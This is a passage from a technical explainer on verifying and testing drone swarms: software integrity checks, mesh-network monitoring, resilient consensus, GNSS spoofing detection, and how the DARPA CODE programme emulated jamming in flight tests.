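The same tools can check files. A CRC detects accidental damage to a program, while a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also detects deliberate changes, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The team has to keep the approved hash somewhere an attacker cannot change it. Changing one byte of a settings file changes its hash completely, so the team should check the settings that all drones share separately from those that legitimately vary, such as ID numbers.

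A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the team approved, which may still contain bugs. The team also needs to compare each drone's hash with the approved list, not just with the other drones' hashes, because eight drones carrying the same wrong version will all match each other.

Some devices check their software automatically when they start. Microchip's chip documentation, *Cyclic Redundancy Check*, describes a start-up program that calculates a CRC over the main program and launches it only if the result matches a value stored at the end of the program file. This detects a failed update or accidentally erased memory, but an intruder can defeat it by replacing both the program and the stored value.

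Secure boot addresses that by using two keys. The developer signs approved software with a private key that never leaves the developer's premises, and the drone has a public key that can check signatures but not make them. When the drone starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the next program's signature before launching it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the swarm controller. Secure boot proves that the developer signed the software, but not that it is the right version for this mission. Unless the designers block older versions, the drone will also start last year's release, which has a valid signature but may have a known fault.

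Remote attestation lets a ground station check what software a drone has loaded. As the drone starts, it hashes each program and records the hashes in a protected chip. The ground station sends a new random number, so that an intruder can't replay an old answer, and the chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes. The station then compares the hashes with its approved list. Without the protected chip, altered software could send the approved hashes instead of its own. Attestation does not show that the software works properly, or that nothing has changed since the drone recorded the hashes.

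All of these methods can miss changes made between checking the software and using it. PX4 keeps its signing key on a removable memory card. If someone removes the card after the morning inspection and restarts the drone, it flies without a key and accepts unsigned commands. A technician might also change a setting before take-off without meaning any harm. Software can also change while it is running. A drone usually copies its program from storage into working memory, where a bit flip or a malicious message that exploits a bug can alter the copy without changing the stored file.

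Koopman and colleagues treat the stored file, the transfer and the working copy as separate things to protect, and suggest rechecking each periodically. Repeating the check just before take-off leaves less time for a file to change before the flight, and another check after landing can show whether it changed during the day. Neither would catch a fault in working memory that appeared in flight and vanished when the drone powered down.

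### The Golden Horde software load

In a US Air Force test, a wrong software version stopped two bombs from flying to the targets they had selected. The bombs were part of Golden Horde, a programme to make bombs share information and choose among targets under rules set before the flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), an F-16 fighter released them on 15 December 2020. They established contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer, determined from their preloaded rules that it was not the most important target, and together identified the two that were. They then flew to a preset fallback location because "an improper weapon software load" kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system.

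The laboratory wrote that the commands were not sent to the navigation system. Its commander, Brigadier General Heather Pringle, gave a slightly different explanation in Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* (2021), saying that the loaded flight software could not accept updates from the processor that ran the collaboration. Defense News reported that the test met nine of its 13 objectives. The laboratory reported a successful second test, with four bombs, in *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021).

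Neither explanation of the first test mentions damaged or tampered files. If the wrong software was an intact, genuine release, it would have passed a checksum, and secure boot would have accepted it. Comparing it with a correct list of approved versions would have caught the mistake. A bench test could have caught it without a list, by giving the collaboration software a new target and checking whether the navigation system changed course. The radios, the sensors and the choice of targets worked in flight, so separate tests of those parts would not have revealed the broken connection. The fallback location also worked, which limited the consequences of the fault.

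### Intact, authentic and true

Data is intact if it has not changed since the sender produced it, authentic if it came from the sender it names, and true if it matches the world. One property does not guarantee another. An unsigned collision warning may be true even though the receiver cannot authenticate it, which is why PX4 accepts it. A replayed position report is intact and authentic, and was true when the drone sent it, but may no longer be true.

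In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, a false satellite signal pushed drone 4 off course, and its position reports led drone 5 to crash into an obstacle. Those reports came from the real drone 4, and nobody altered them in transit. Drone 5 would still have crashed if every message had carried a CRC and a valid signature and every drone had run approved software.

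## What does monitoring the mesh network reveal, and what does it miss?

Besides checking each message, a swarm can run a network monitor, software that collects statistics on the traffic between drones over seconds or minutes and raises an alarm when the statistics look abnormal.

Most monitors start with heartbeats, short messages that each drone sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. Routine position reports can do the same job. If the messages are numbered, the receiver can count the gaps and work out a delivery rate. Timestamps also let it work out the delay, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. Drones often set their clocks from satellite signals, so jamming those signals can make the delay figures wrong. The radio measures signal strength and background noise. Each drone lists the neighbours it can hear, and the monitor combines the lists into a map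 of the network. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (McManus, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone network flown outdoors whose operators see live changes in throughput, signal quality, neighbours and message routes.

Comparing these measurements can suggest why messages are being lost. If signal strength and delivery fall together, the neighbour has probably flown out of range or behind a hill. If the radio picks up plenty of energy but decodes few messages, interference is more likely. But Yang and colleagues describe jammers that disrupt reception without a large rise in energy, by sending weak signals that resemble the radio's own coding.

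Drones send their neighbour lists over the same mesh that the lists describe. If a link fails, the report of its failure may not reach the ground station, so the station's map is least reliable where the network has just broken.

### How long to wait for a silent drone

A drone needs a rule for when to declare a silent neighbour lost. Suppose each of eight drones sends two heartbeats a second and declares a neighbour lost after missing a set number of its heartbeats in a row. The table shows how often some drone in the group would wrongly declare a working neighbour lost if heartbeat losses were independent. The 40% column uses the average loss that Phillips and colleagues measured outdoors.

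| Heartbeats missed in a row | Timeout | Mistakes at 10% loss | Mistakes at 40% loss | Distance flown at 10 m/s before the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 s | one every 17 minutes | one every 1.5 seconds | 25 m |
| 10 | 5 s | one every 3 years | one every 2.4 minutes | 50 m |
| 20 | 10 s | practically none | one every 16 days | 100 m |

A longer timeout prevents most of these mistakes but leaves a crashed drone's task undone for longer. The right setting depends heavily on the loss rate, so a timeout that works well in the hangar may be useless outdoors. Real losses also tend to come in runs, and a drone that spends 12 seconds behind a hill will exceed all three timeouts.

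Some detectors adjust the timeout to the recent pattern of arrivals. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) compared 13 detectors in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* A ◇P detector may make mistakes at first but must eventually suspect every crashed machine and no working one. That guarantee usually assumes that delays eventually stay below some limit, and a jammer can prevent this for an entire flight. The team recorded 24 hours of heartbeats per experiment on PlanetLab, a network of research computers, and replayed the recordings to most of the detectors. No detector was best in every test, but when they had half a second to notice a crash, one that tracks both a short and a long history of delays did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. With less time, the best choice varied much more. The computers were in fixed locations, so the ranking may not apply to drones.

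A detector can also report a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no, so each part of the controller can have its own threshold. The controller might give a silent drone more room after one second but wait ten before reassigning its task. The fading claims in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* work in a similar way. A drone's claim to a place in the formation halves in strength over a set period unless the drone renews it, and expires after about seven of those periods. Collision avoidance relies on each drone's own short-range sensing, not on the claims, so a mistake about which drones are still working may leave a gap in the formation but should not cause a crash. Drones overlapped in five of 21,088 simulated runs.

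The timeout is only part of the delay. *Dyna-5G* (2024) describes swarms of five, eight and ten drones that communicate over their own mobile network. The software removes a drone once it has missed too many heartbeats and failed a check of its mobile connection. Recovery took about 2.5 seconds, about 86% of which was spent on procedures in the mobile network.

A timeout shows only that a drone has gone silent, but reports from several drones can narrow down why. If seven drones hear each other but none hears drone 3, the problem is probably at drone 3, which may have crashed, lost its transmitter or flown behind a building. If all eight lose contact at once, jamming is more likely than eight simultaneous breakdowns, though a shared software fault could have the same effect. Drone 3 cannot make these comparisons alone, because it lacks data on whether the others can still hear each other.

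### A neighbour count can hide a weak link

Suppose the eight drones fly as two groups of four. Each drone links to the other three in its group, and a single link joins the groups. Six drones have three neighbours and two have four, so the average is 3.25. In a ring, where each drone links only to the drones on either side, the average is 2. The grouped swarm has the higher average, but losing the link between its groups splits it in half, while the ring stays connected after losing any one link.

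Algebraic connectivity reflects this difference. To calculate it, the monitor writes the network as an 8 × 8 table called the Laplacian matrix, with one row and one column for each drone. The diagonal holds each drone's number of neighbours, and the other cells hold −1 where two drones have a link and 0 otherwise. A number λ is an eigenvalue of this matrix if multiplying the matrix by some list of eight numbers, not all zero, gives the same list multiplied by λ. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest is the algebraic connectivity, which is 0 only if the network has split.

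An equivalent definition shows why it detects weak links. Give each drone a number x so that the eight numbers add up to zero, and calculate:

sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links ÷ sum of xᵢ² over all drones

The algebraic connectivity is the lowest value this fraction can take. If a network is easy to split in two, the monitor can give similar numbers to drones in the same part and different numbers to drones in different parts. Only the few links between the parts then add much to the numerator, so the fraction is small.

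For a ring of eight, the result is 2 − 2 cos(360° ÷ 8) = 0.586.

For the two groups, the numbers in one group mirror those in the other with the sign reversed. Call the number for a drone at the end of the joining link a, and the number for each of the other three drones in its group b. The matrix gives two equations:

b − a = λb

5a − 3b = λa

Combining them gives λ² − 6λ + 2 = 0, whose smaller solution is 3 − √7 ≈ 0.354. The two groups therefore score lower than the ring, although they have 13 links and the ring has 8.

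The score also indicates how quickly the drones can agree. If each drone steadily moves its estimate of, say, the wind direction towards its neighbours' estimates, the slowest-fading disagreement shrinks about 1.7 times as fast in the ring as in the two groups.

Weighting each link by its delivery rate can give early warning of a split. If only the link joining the two groups deteriorates, delivering 60% of its messages, the score drops from 0.354 to 0.242 while the neighbour count stays at 3.25. If that link fails completely, the score drops to 0. A ring that loses a link becomes a chain, which scores 0.152 but still connects every drone. A test team that sees the score falling could steer a drone into the gap before the swarm splits.

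### False data from a trusted drone

Good connectivity also helps false data spread. Suppose eight drones need to agree on a search height, and each repeatedly averages its own proposal with its neighbours'. One drone has a faulty sensor or is running an intruder's software, and always proposes 400 metres. Another drone proposes 40 metres and receives 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 400. The average of all eight values is about 85 metres.

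A common defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. As *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) recounts, LeBlanc and colleagues worked out which networks this defence needs, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) lists the steps:

1. The team chooses F, the number of misbehaving neighbours that each drone should tolerate.
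2. Each drone discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F set to 1, the drone discards 400 and 38 and gets an average of 40.8 metres. This requires no information about which neighbour is sending a false value or about the rest of the network.

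The rule works only if enough information passes between different parts of the swarm. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside that group. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest drone has more than F misbehaving neighbours, the honest drones will eventually agree.

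Zhang and colleagues give an example of a well-connected network that still fails to reach agreement. With eight drones, it has two fully linked groups of four, as before, but each drone is also linked to one partner in the other group. Every drone has four neighbours, and the swarm would have to lose at least four drones before any part of it was cut off. Suppose one group proposes 40 metres, the other proposes 60, and F is 1. Each drone in the 40-metre group receives a single 60, discards it as extreme and stays at 40. The other group stays at 60 for the same reason. The two groups never agree, even though no drone sends false values.

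| Network of eight drones | Average neighbours | Algebraic connectivity | Robustness | Misbehaving neighbours the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one link between them | 3.25 | 0.354 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.586 | 1 | 0 |
| Two groups, four links between them | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Every drone linked to every other | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Even when all eight drones can receive each other's messages, the guarantee covers only one misbehaving neighbour, because covering two would require a 5-robust network and a network of eight drones can be at most 4-robust. Other methods can handle one misbehaving drone in the two-group network with four links, but according to Zhang and colleagues they typically require every drone to have information about the entire network, which is hard when links keep changing.

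Checking robustness is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as the network grows. With eight drones, there are 3,025 pairs of groups to check, which a small computer can do almost instantly, but with a hundred drones there are about 10⁴⁷ pairs. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the exact calculation into a standard optimisation problem, which avoids listing every pair but can still be slow in the worst case. *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (2022) offers a random test. Each run rejects an inadequate network with a probability of at least two thirds, so the chance that ten runs all accept one is at most 1 in 59,049. However, the test may also reject some networks that are robust enough.

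Networks like the two-group example may be rare, since Zhang and colleagues found that robustness and ordinary connectivity go together in several common models of random networks. But a swarm's network is not random, and two search parties flying side by side could easily produce a pattern of partners like the one that fails in the example.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The filter keeps the honest drones within the range of their own starting values, but a drone that falsely proposes 43 metres can still pull the others towards 43. The filter also discards information from honest drones. If only one drone has seen a power line and proposes climbing to 70 metres, the others will ignore it. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies the filter to neighbours' positions. That makes sense for holding a formation, but a drone avoiding collisions cannot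 safely ignore a neighbour just because its position is unusual.

### Attacks that leave no trace

An attack may also produce measurements that look completely normal. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when this can happen in systems where software controls a physical process. They assumed that the system is linear, so the effects of two inputs add together, and that the attacker knows everything about it.

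An attack is undetectable if the system could have produced exactly the same measurements without it, possibly from a different starting state. In symbols:

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y stands for the measurements, x₁ and x₂ for two possible starting states, u for the attack and 0 for no attack. If the equation holds, a monitor that raises an alarm under the attack would also raise one during some normal flight.

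Suppose two drones fly 20 metres apart and a monitor measures only the distance between them. An attacker pushes both drones east at 5 centimetres per second. After 200 seconds they are 10 metres off course, but the monitor has measured 20 metres throughout, as it would have without the attack. Knowing where the drones started does not help, because they start in the same positions with or without the attack. Their satellite positions do not help either if the attacker has spoofed them to match the planned course.

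Checking how measurements change over time exposes many attacks that checking each moment separately would miss. If a drone's reported position jumps 100 metres in a second, both positions may be plausible even though the movement between them is not. Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that a monitor that uses the system's physics in this way is much harder to fool, because the false data must obey the same physics at every instant.

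Identifying which part of a system is giving false readings takes more evidence than detecting that something is wrong. If a drone has two altimeters that read 40 and 60 metres, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. If a third altimeter reads 40, the 60 is probably the wrong reading. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved more generally that a monitor can identify any attack on k components only if it could detect every attack on up to 2k. Each extra sensor adds expense, weight and power use, and three altimeters of the same model may all fail in the same way.

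These results describe the worst case, and a real attacker will rarely know a swarm's exact state. But Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attacker can also hide false data within the normal range of sensor noise.

### Ranging, landmarks and test signals

Drones can measure the distances between them by radio, without satellites, and compare the results with their reported positions. *SwarmRaft* (2025) uses these distances and the neighbours' positions to work out where a drone could be, then measures how far the drone's reported position lies outside that area. It treats the report as suspicious if the gap is more than three standard deviations above its normal average. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 1 check in 740 would exceed that threshold by chance. For eight drones checked ten times a second, that would be a false alarm about every nine seconds, so a single alarm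 should not trigger an emergency response.

Ranging can expose a spoofed drone when its neighbours are reporting correctly, but it cannot detect spoofing that shifts the whole swarm together. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated such a shift and tested an existing detector that compares positions with distances. The detector flagged only 1.7% of the attacks, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate its threshold allowed.

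Their remedy is to give some drones an independent way to find their position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radio that measures its distance to fixed beacons. The other drones can then calculate their positions from their distances to those drones. In 20 simulated runs where spoofing shifted satellite positions by about 10 metres, the median position error for the drones without such equipment was 0.39 metres.

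The extra equipment has its own errors. In Park and Yoo's simulations, the smallest detectable spoofing speed was about 2.66 times the rate at which the independent position drifted, plus 1.3 centimetres per second. If the position drifts by 1 centimetre per second, an attack slower than about 4 centimetres per second could go unnoticed. At that speed, the swarm would be 12 metres off course after five minutes. Errors also grow if too few drones carry the equipment. With three equipped drones, the error for the most distant drones rose from 14.5 metres in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 metres in a swarm of 128. When 10% of the equipped drones failed in the same way at the same time, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%.

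Real transmitters cannot shift every drone in a swarm by exactly the same amount, as Park and Yoo showed in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026). Satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals reach a small swarm as an almost flat wave. A transmitter 5 kilometres away produces a curved wave, which lags 20 centimetres behind a flat one at the edge of a 90-metre swarm. Changing when the transmitter sends the signal cannot remove the curve. In simulations of 16 drones flying straight, a test for this curve detected the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows, compared with at most 5% for an earlier method.

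The false-alarm rate was 1 in 512 windows, or about one every 85 minutes of continuous checking. If the windows were independent, the test would have a 57% chance of catching an attack within a minute at the low end of the detection range. An attacker can avoid detection by moving the transmitters farther away. The drones also need extra radio capacity to share their raw satellite measurements, and jamming the mesh would stop this sharing.

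A monitor can also send a test signal, such as a small movement that the attacker does not expect. This exposes an attacker who replays old measurements, because the recording will not contain the movement. It does not reveal the drift of the two drones moving east. If the monitor tells one of them to move 2 metres further away, the distance rises from 20 to 22 metres with or without the drift. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved this for linear systems in general. The effects of the attack and the test signal add together, so the signal cannot expose an attack that left no trace before it.

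Test movements can still expose weaker attacks. In Park and Yoo's simulations, turning in formation revealed the nearby transmitters in every window, as long as the drones' receivers could measure changes in signal frequency very precisely. Each movement uses battery and interrupts the search, so a swarm might make one only when there is already some reason to suspect an attack.

### How often the alarm is wrong

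Published false-alarm rates from drone meshes in flight are scarce. *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (Alruwaili and Tunc, 2026) reports about 98.6% accuracy for a detector that looks for attacks in network traffic. The detector ran on Raspberry Pi 4 computers, which are small enough for a drone to carry, and was tested on traffic recorded from a real drone network. An accuracy figure does not show how the errors divide between false alarms and missed attacks. If eight drones each checked their traffic once a second and wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal traffic, together they would raise about 400 false alarms an hour.

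Detection accuracy also depends on the recorded data used for testing. Gharami and Moni (2025), in *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks*, report 99.99% accuracy on one dataset and 96.85% on another, or 1 error per 10,000 judgements versus 315. Outdoor conditions could differ from those in both datasets. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) notes that ordinary interference, such as overlapping Wi-Fi, can cause false jamming alarms, while a jammer that blends in with normal traffic can go undetected.

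A detector can score well overall and still fail often on one kind of case. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested software that listens for the radio link between a drone and its remote control. One version reached 99.2% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case in the main test, but wrongly reported a drone in 30 of 60 recordings of a remote control switched on with no drone present. Retraining and a stricter detection threshold cut such errors from 35% to 5% across all the models tested. However, the share of real links confirmed also fell, from 90% to 40%, and 42% of recordings got no verdict. The recordings came from three drone models at close range indoors.

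In their work on shifted swarms, Park and Yoo also built a monitor that compares each drone's satellite position with its motion sensors. It caught all 20 simulated attacks, at every speed they tried, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Ten runs are too few to pin down the false-alarm rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The diagnostic battery already includes flights with no fault, so the team can count false alarms without any extra flying by leaving the monitor on during them. The team should do this before it lets an alarm trigger a landing, because at one false alarm in ten flights, the monitor could end more missions than attacks do.

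## How are jamming and false positions reproduced in a test?

Testers can transmit a real jamming signal at a swarm, but the signal may also disrupt the test aircraft's safety systems and the navigation of nearby airliners and ambulances. Many tests therefore reproduce the effects of jamming without the signal. One well-documented example comes from CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. CODE aimed to let existing uncrewed aircraft work as a team under one person's control while an enemy blocks their radios and satellite navigation. Its test system, the White Force Network, was named after the neutral side that referees a military exercise.

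### Deleting messages after the radio receives them

In the system that Scheidt and colleagues describe, a simulator on the ground tracks every aircraft, real or virtual, along with simulated trucks, tanks and jammers. A second program, on each real aircraft, intercepts everything that enters or leaves the swarm controller. When an aircraft flies too close to a simulated jammer, its radio still receives messages normally, but the program deletes or delays them before the controller can read them. Messages get through again if the aircraft flies back out of range.

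The onboard program also adds messages from virtual aircraft, which run the real CODE software on the ground, so the controller treats them as teammates. For the next phase, the team planned to have the program add simulated targets to the list that the image recognition software produces from the aircraft's camera pictures, because drawing convincing objects into live video is much harder. The program could also delete a real truck from the list once a simulated missile had destroyed it. The drawback is that the recognition software never has to find the simulated targets itself.

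Injected data has to arrive on time. If it is late, the controller may act on a situation that no longer matches what the other aircraft are responding to, which can invalidate the run. CODE required more than 50 injections a second, so they came less than 20 milliseconds apart. An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers less than 0.6 metres between injections at that rate.

A ground computer could not meet that deadline over a radio link, so the team split the work. The ground simulator modelled hundreds of vehicles with simple equations of motion, and the onboard program handled nearby ones in more detail, using the aircraft's current position and camera direction. To save radio capacity, the ground simulator sent each aircraft only the reports that could affect it. If a camera could see for 1 kilometre, for example, the aircraft received nothing about vehicles farther away.

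### Giving the controller a false position

The simulator determines whether a jammer blocks an aircraft's satellite navigation by calculating the slant range, the straight-line distance between them. An aircraft 4 kilometres away along the ground and 3 kilometres up has a slant range of 5 kilometres. Once the aircraft is within the jammer's reach, the controller receives a position with a growing error, as if the aircraft were navigating by its motion sensors alone. The ground simulator calculates the error from an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare.

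The controller receives the false position, but the autopilot keeps the true one, because an aircraft that is really lost could leave the test area or hit something. A command filter corrects for the difference between the two positions by subtracting it from each command before the autopilot receives it.

Suppose the error has grown until the controller receives a position 100 metres too far east. The controller's target is a point 1,000 metres east of the start.

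| Has the controller worked out the error? | Command filter | Controller's command | Autopilot receives | Where the aircraft goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On | 1,000 m | 900 m | 100 m short |
| Yes, from a landmark | On | 1,100 m | 1,000 m | To the right place |
| No | Off | 1,000 m | 1,000 m | To the right place |
| Yes, from a landmark | Off | 1,100 m | 1,100 m | 100 m too far |

With real jamming, the autopilot would have the same error as the controller, and the aircraft would end up where the first two rows show. Without the filter, the results are reversed, so a controller that missed the error would reach the target and one that corrected for it would overshoot.

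Scheidt and colleagues used this method to simulate jamming. A team could adapt it to spoofing by keeping the satellite signal marked as healthy.

### The watchdog and the smart switch

CODE flew on the RQ-23 TigerShark, a light propeller aircraft with a pilot at a ground station. Two extra devices protected the aircraft from the experimental software.

One was the watchdog, a small separate computer that passed on only permitted commands. It blocked any command to terminate the aircraft, for example. It also translated commands from a NATO standard format into the autopilot's own format, so the controller could reach the autopilot only through the watchdog.

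The other was a smart switch between the CODE equipment and the aircraft's normal network. It limited CODE's traffic so that it could not overwhelm the systems needed for safe flight. If the pilot's link to the aircraft failed for longer than a set time, the switch disconnected the CODE equipment and the crew followed the usual lost-link procedure.

These precautions are sensible, but they mean that CODE never controlled an aircraft through a long, complete loss of radio contact. The test system also ran on the same onboard computer as the swarm controller and used the same radio that the aircraft used to reach one another. An overloaded computer could have affected both programs, and real packet loss could have delayed updates to the simulated error. Scheidt and colleagues do not report either problem.

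### From China Lake to Yuma

The first flights with the White Force Network took place in April and May 2017 at China Lake, a US Navy test centre in California. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon led the two competing teams, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), and each team had two main test events. In a typical test plan, aircraft entered a marked area containing a simulated jammer, avoided obstacles, circled a point of interest and left. The ground system logged each aircraft's position relative to every active jammer, so engineers could check that messages had been lost when they should have been.

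Scheidt and colleagues report that the test system met all its requirements. The most persistent problems were frequent changes to operating systems and onboard computer settings, and difficulty keeping firewalls and network ports consistent. The paper concludes that CODE demonstrated the abilities needed to operate without communications or satellite navigation, but it does not give the number of runs or a success rate for either controller.

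In 2018, the programme moved to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona for three weeks of tests with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft, the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that year. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes the aircraft sharing information, dividing up the mission and responding to unexpected threats. In some scenarios, the aircraft were denied communications and satellite navigation for long periods.

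Only six of the 30 aircraft were real, and the rest existed only in a computer on the ground. Of the 435 possible pairs of aircraft, just 15 could exchange messages directly between two flying radios. The tests could show how the controller divided work among 30 aircraft, but they revealed far less about a radio network of that size.

The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real and up to 14 virtual aircraft over four runs (DARPA, 2019). The TigerSharks stood in for the aircraft meant to carry CODE and had about a tenth of their speed and performance, so the team scaled the simulated threats to match (Mike Ball, *DARPA Successfully Tests UAV Swarming Technologies*, 2019).

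If the team made all distances ten times smaller, an aircraft flying at a tenth of the speed would still cross a jammed area in the same time, and a half-second message delay would matter about as much. But the slower aircraft would turn too tightly. At a given bank angle, turning radius depends on the square of speed, so a tenth of the speed gives a hundredth of the radius, which is ten times tighter relative to the smaller map. A TigerShark could therefore still turn in time after a late warning from the controller when the faster aircraft could not.

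### What the White Force Network leaves untested

During the CODE flights, the radios worked normally while software discarded what they received. Under real jamming, a receiver may decode some messages and lose others, and the mesh may use up capacity searching for new routes, but the flights did not test either effect. They also could not show whether a network monitor would recognise jamming, because the measured signal strength and background noise would have looked normal.

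The rule for deleting messages was simple too. It depended on the jammer's power and its position relative to the receiver, but whether a message gets through also depends on how strongly the sender's signal arrives. Bertizzolo, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *SwarmControl*, a study of drone radio networks, use the standard measure of a link's quality:

link quality = power received from the sender ÷ (background noise + power received from all other transmitters)

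A jammer increases the denominator of this fraction. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance, so a signal from a neighbour 100 metres away arrives 400 times as strong as one from an identical radio 2 kilometres away. Two drones flying close together may therefore still be able to communicate where both have lost contact with the rest of the swarm. Under CODE's rule, a receiver inside the jammed area loses near and distant neighbours together. This makes the test harsh in one respect, but it does not show how the controller copes with half-working links, which may be harder for it to interpret. The slant-range calculation also left out hills and buildings, although Scheidt and colleagues noted that later phases might use more detailed physics.

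The autopilot had a good satellite position throughout, so the flights did not test how it reacts to a bad one. A jammed autopilot might drift, switch to another flight mode or start landing, whatever the swarm controller commands. The simulated drift also only roughly matches the errors of real motion sensors. If a sensor measures acceleration with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error in straight flight is half that error times the square of the time, or 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Turns, vibration and temperature change how the error grows. A controller that works with the simulated drift may fail with a sensor whose error grows faster.

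The ground simulator could include vehicles steered by people, so a person could in principle play an enemy who watches the swarm and moves a jammer in response. But the player could produce only the effects that the programmers had built in, so someone who found a weakness in the radio itself could not use it in the test.

### Cables, chambers and open air

Other methods fill some of these gaps. A channel emulator connects radios by cable and weakens, delays and mixes their signals as if the drones were flying. It can also add interference without disturbing anyone outside the test, because the signals stay in the cables. For satellite navigation, a signal generator feeds the receiver false satellite signals by cable while a computer simulates the flight, so the test includes the autopilot's reaction without risking a real drone.

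Cabled tests leave out the antennas, so the team has to model what happens when a drone banks and its body comes between its antenna and a neighbour. A full emulation also has to reproduce every one-way link as the drones move, and the number of links grows from 56 for eight drones to 870 for 30.

A shielded chamber is a metal room that keeps signals in, usually with absorbent walls to reduce echoes. The team can use real antennas and real interference there, but the drones can barely move. If false satellite signals indicate that a stationary drone is flying at 10 metres per second, its motion sensors will still show no movement. The autopilot may then reject the signals because of a mismatch that would not exist in flight. The team can simulate the motion sensors too, but then the test no longer includes the real ones.

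Flying drones in an ordinary indoor laboratory tests real radios in motion, but over short distances and among walls that reflect signals. Bertizzolo and colleagues flew drones with programmable radios indoors under different interference conditions and reported that their method carried 159% more data on average than existing methods.

| Method | Most realistic part | Repeatability | Cost | Main risk |
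|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software emulation in flight | Controller, aircraft and weather | High for the interference, lower for the flight | Ordinary flight costs after the software is built | Collision or loss of an aircraft |
| Cabled emulator | Radio and satellite receivers | Very high | Rises steeply with the number of drones | Little physical risk |
| Shielded chamber | Receivers and antennas together | High | An expensive room that many users may share | Little physical risk |
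| Open-air jamming | The whole system, in flight | Low | High, with months of planning | Lost aircraft and disruption to outsiders |

The methods are most useful in combination. For example, a team could record which messages are lost during one night of open-air jamming, then replay that pattern in thousands of software runs to give the emulation realistic bursts of loss. However, the recording cannot show how much reception the drones would have regained if a better controller had steered them behind a hill.

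### Five hours a night at Edwards

Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can affect receivers far outside the test area. Edwards Air Force Base in California dealt with this by inviting many users to share one event, the Developmental Test Navigation Festival, or NAVFEST.

Christopher Ball (2017), in *Defense, academia test systems for GPS denial*, describes the preparations for the first one. The jammers could affect aircraft at 30,000 feet, so the organisers began planning months ahead and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, when airline traffic was lightest. This limited the test to between 1 and 6 a.m. The team modelled how far the interference would spread at altitude and on the ground, and found that it might reach a few small towns. The team contacted the local emergency services and set up phone lines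 so that they or the FAA could ask for the jammers to be switched off.

At ten minutes a flight, with no gaps between flights, a team could fly 30 times in five hours. The 45-run set described earlier, which covers every combination of three factors, would take two nights. The 183-run set would take seven, about as long as the whole 2017 event. The team would probably also have to fit its runs around the interference other participants wanted.

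*DT NAVFEST tests Air Force systems in GPS-denied environment* (Casem, 2019) reports that more than 20 aircraft took part in the second NAVFEST. The event again ran at night, and the FAA warned pilots that satellite navigation might be unreliable across southern California and beyond. David Sunga, a technical consultant for the event, said jamming tests are often too expensive and difficult for a single customer. The organisers reported that participants confirmed some of their expectations and found deficiencies, some of which might require a redesign.

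Both accounts of NAVFEST describe jamming of satellite navigation, not of the radio links between drones, so a swarm could go through the event with its mesh network intact. Open-air spoofing would be even more dangerous than jamming, because a passing aircraft might accept a false position without any warning.

### Getting access to a jamming range

In July 2025, C4ISRNET reported that the Department of Defense, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission must each approve tests that interfere with satellite navigation or communications. Outside military bases, a team also needs a waiver to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Many test ranges lack jamming equipment, and the best-equipped ones, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are busy with large military programmes.

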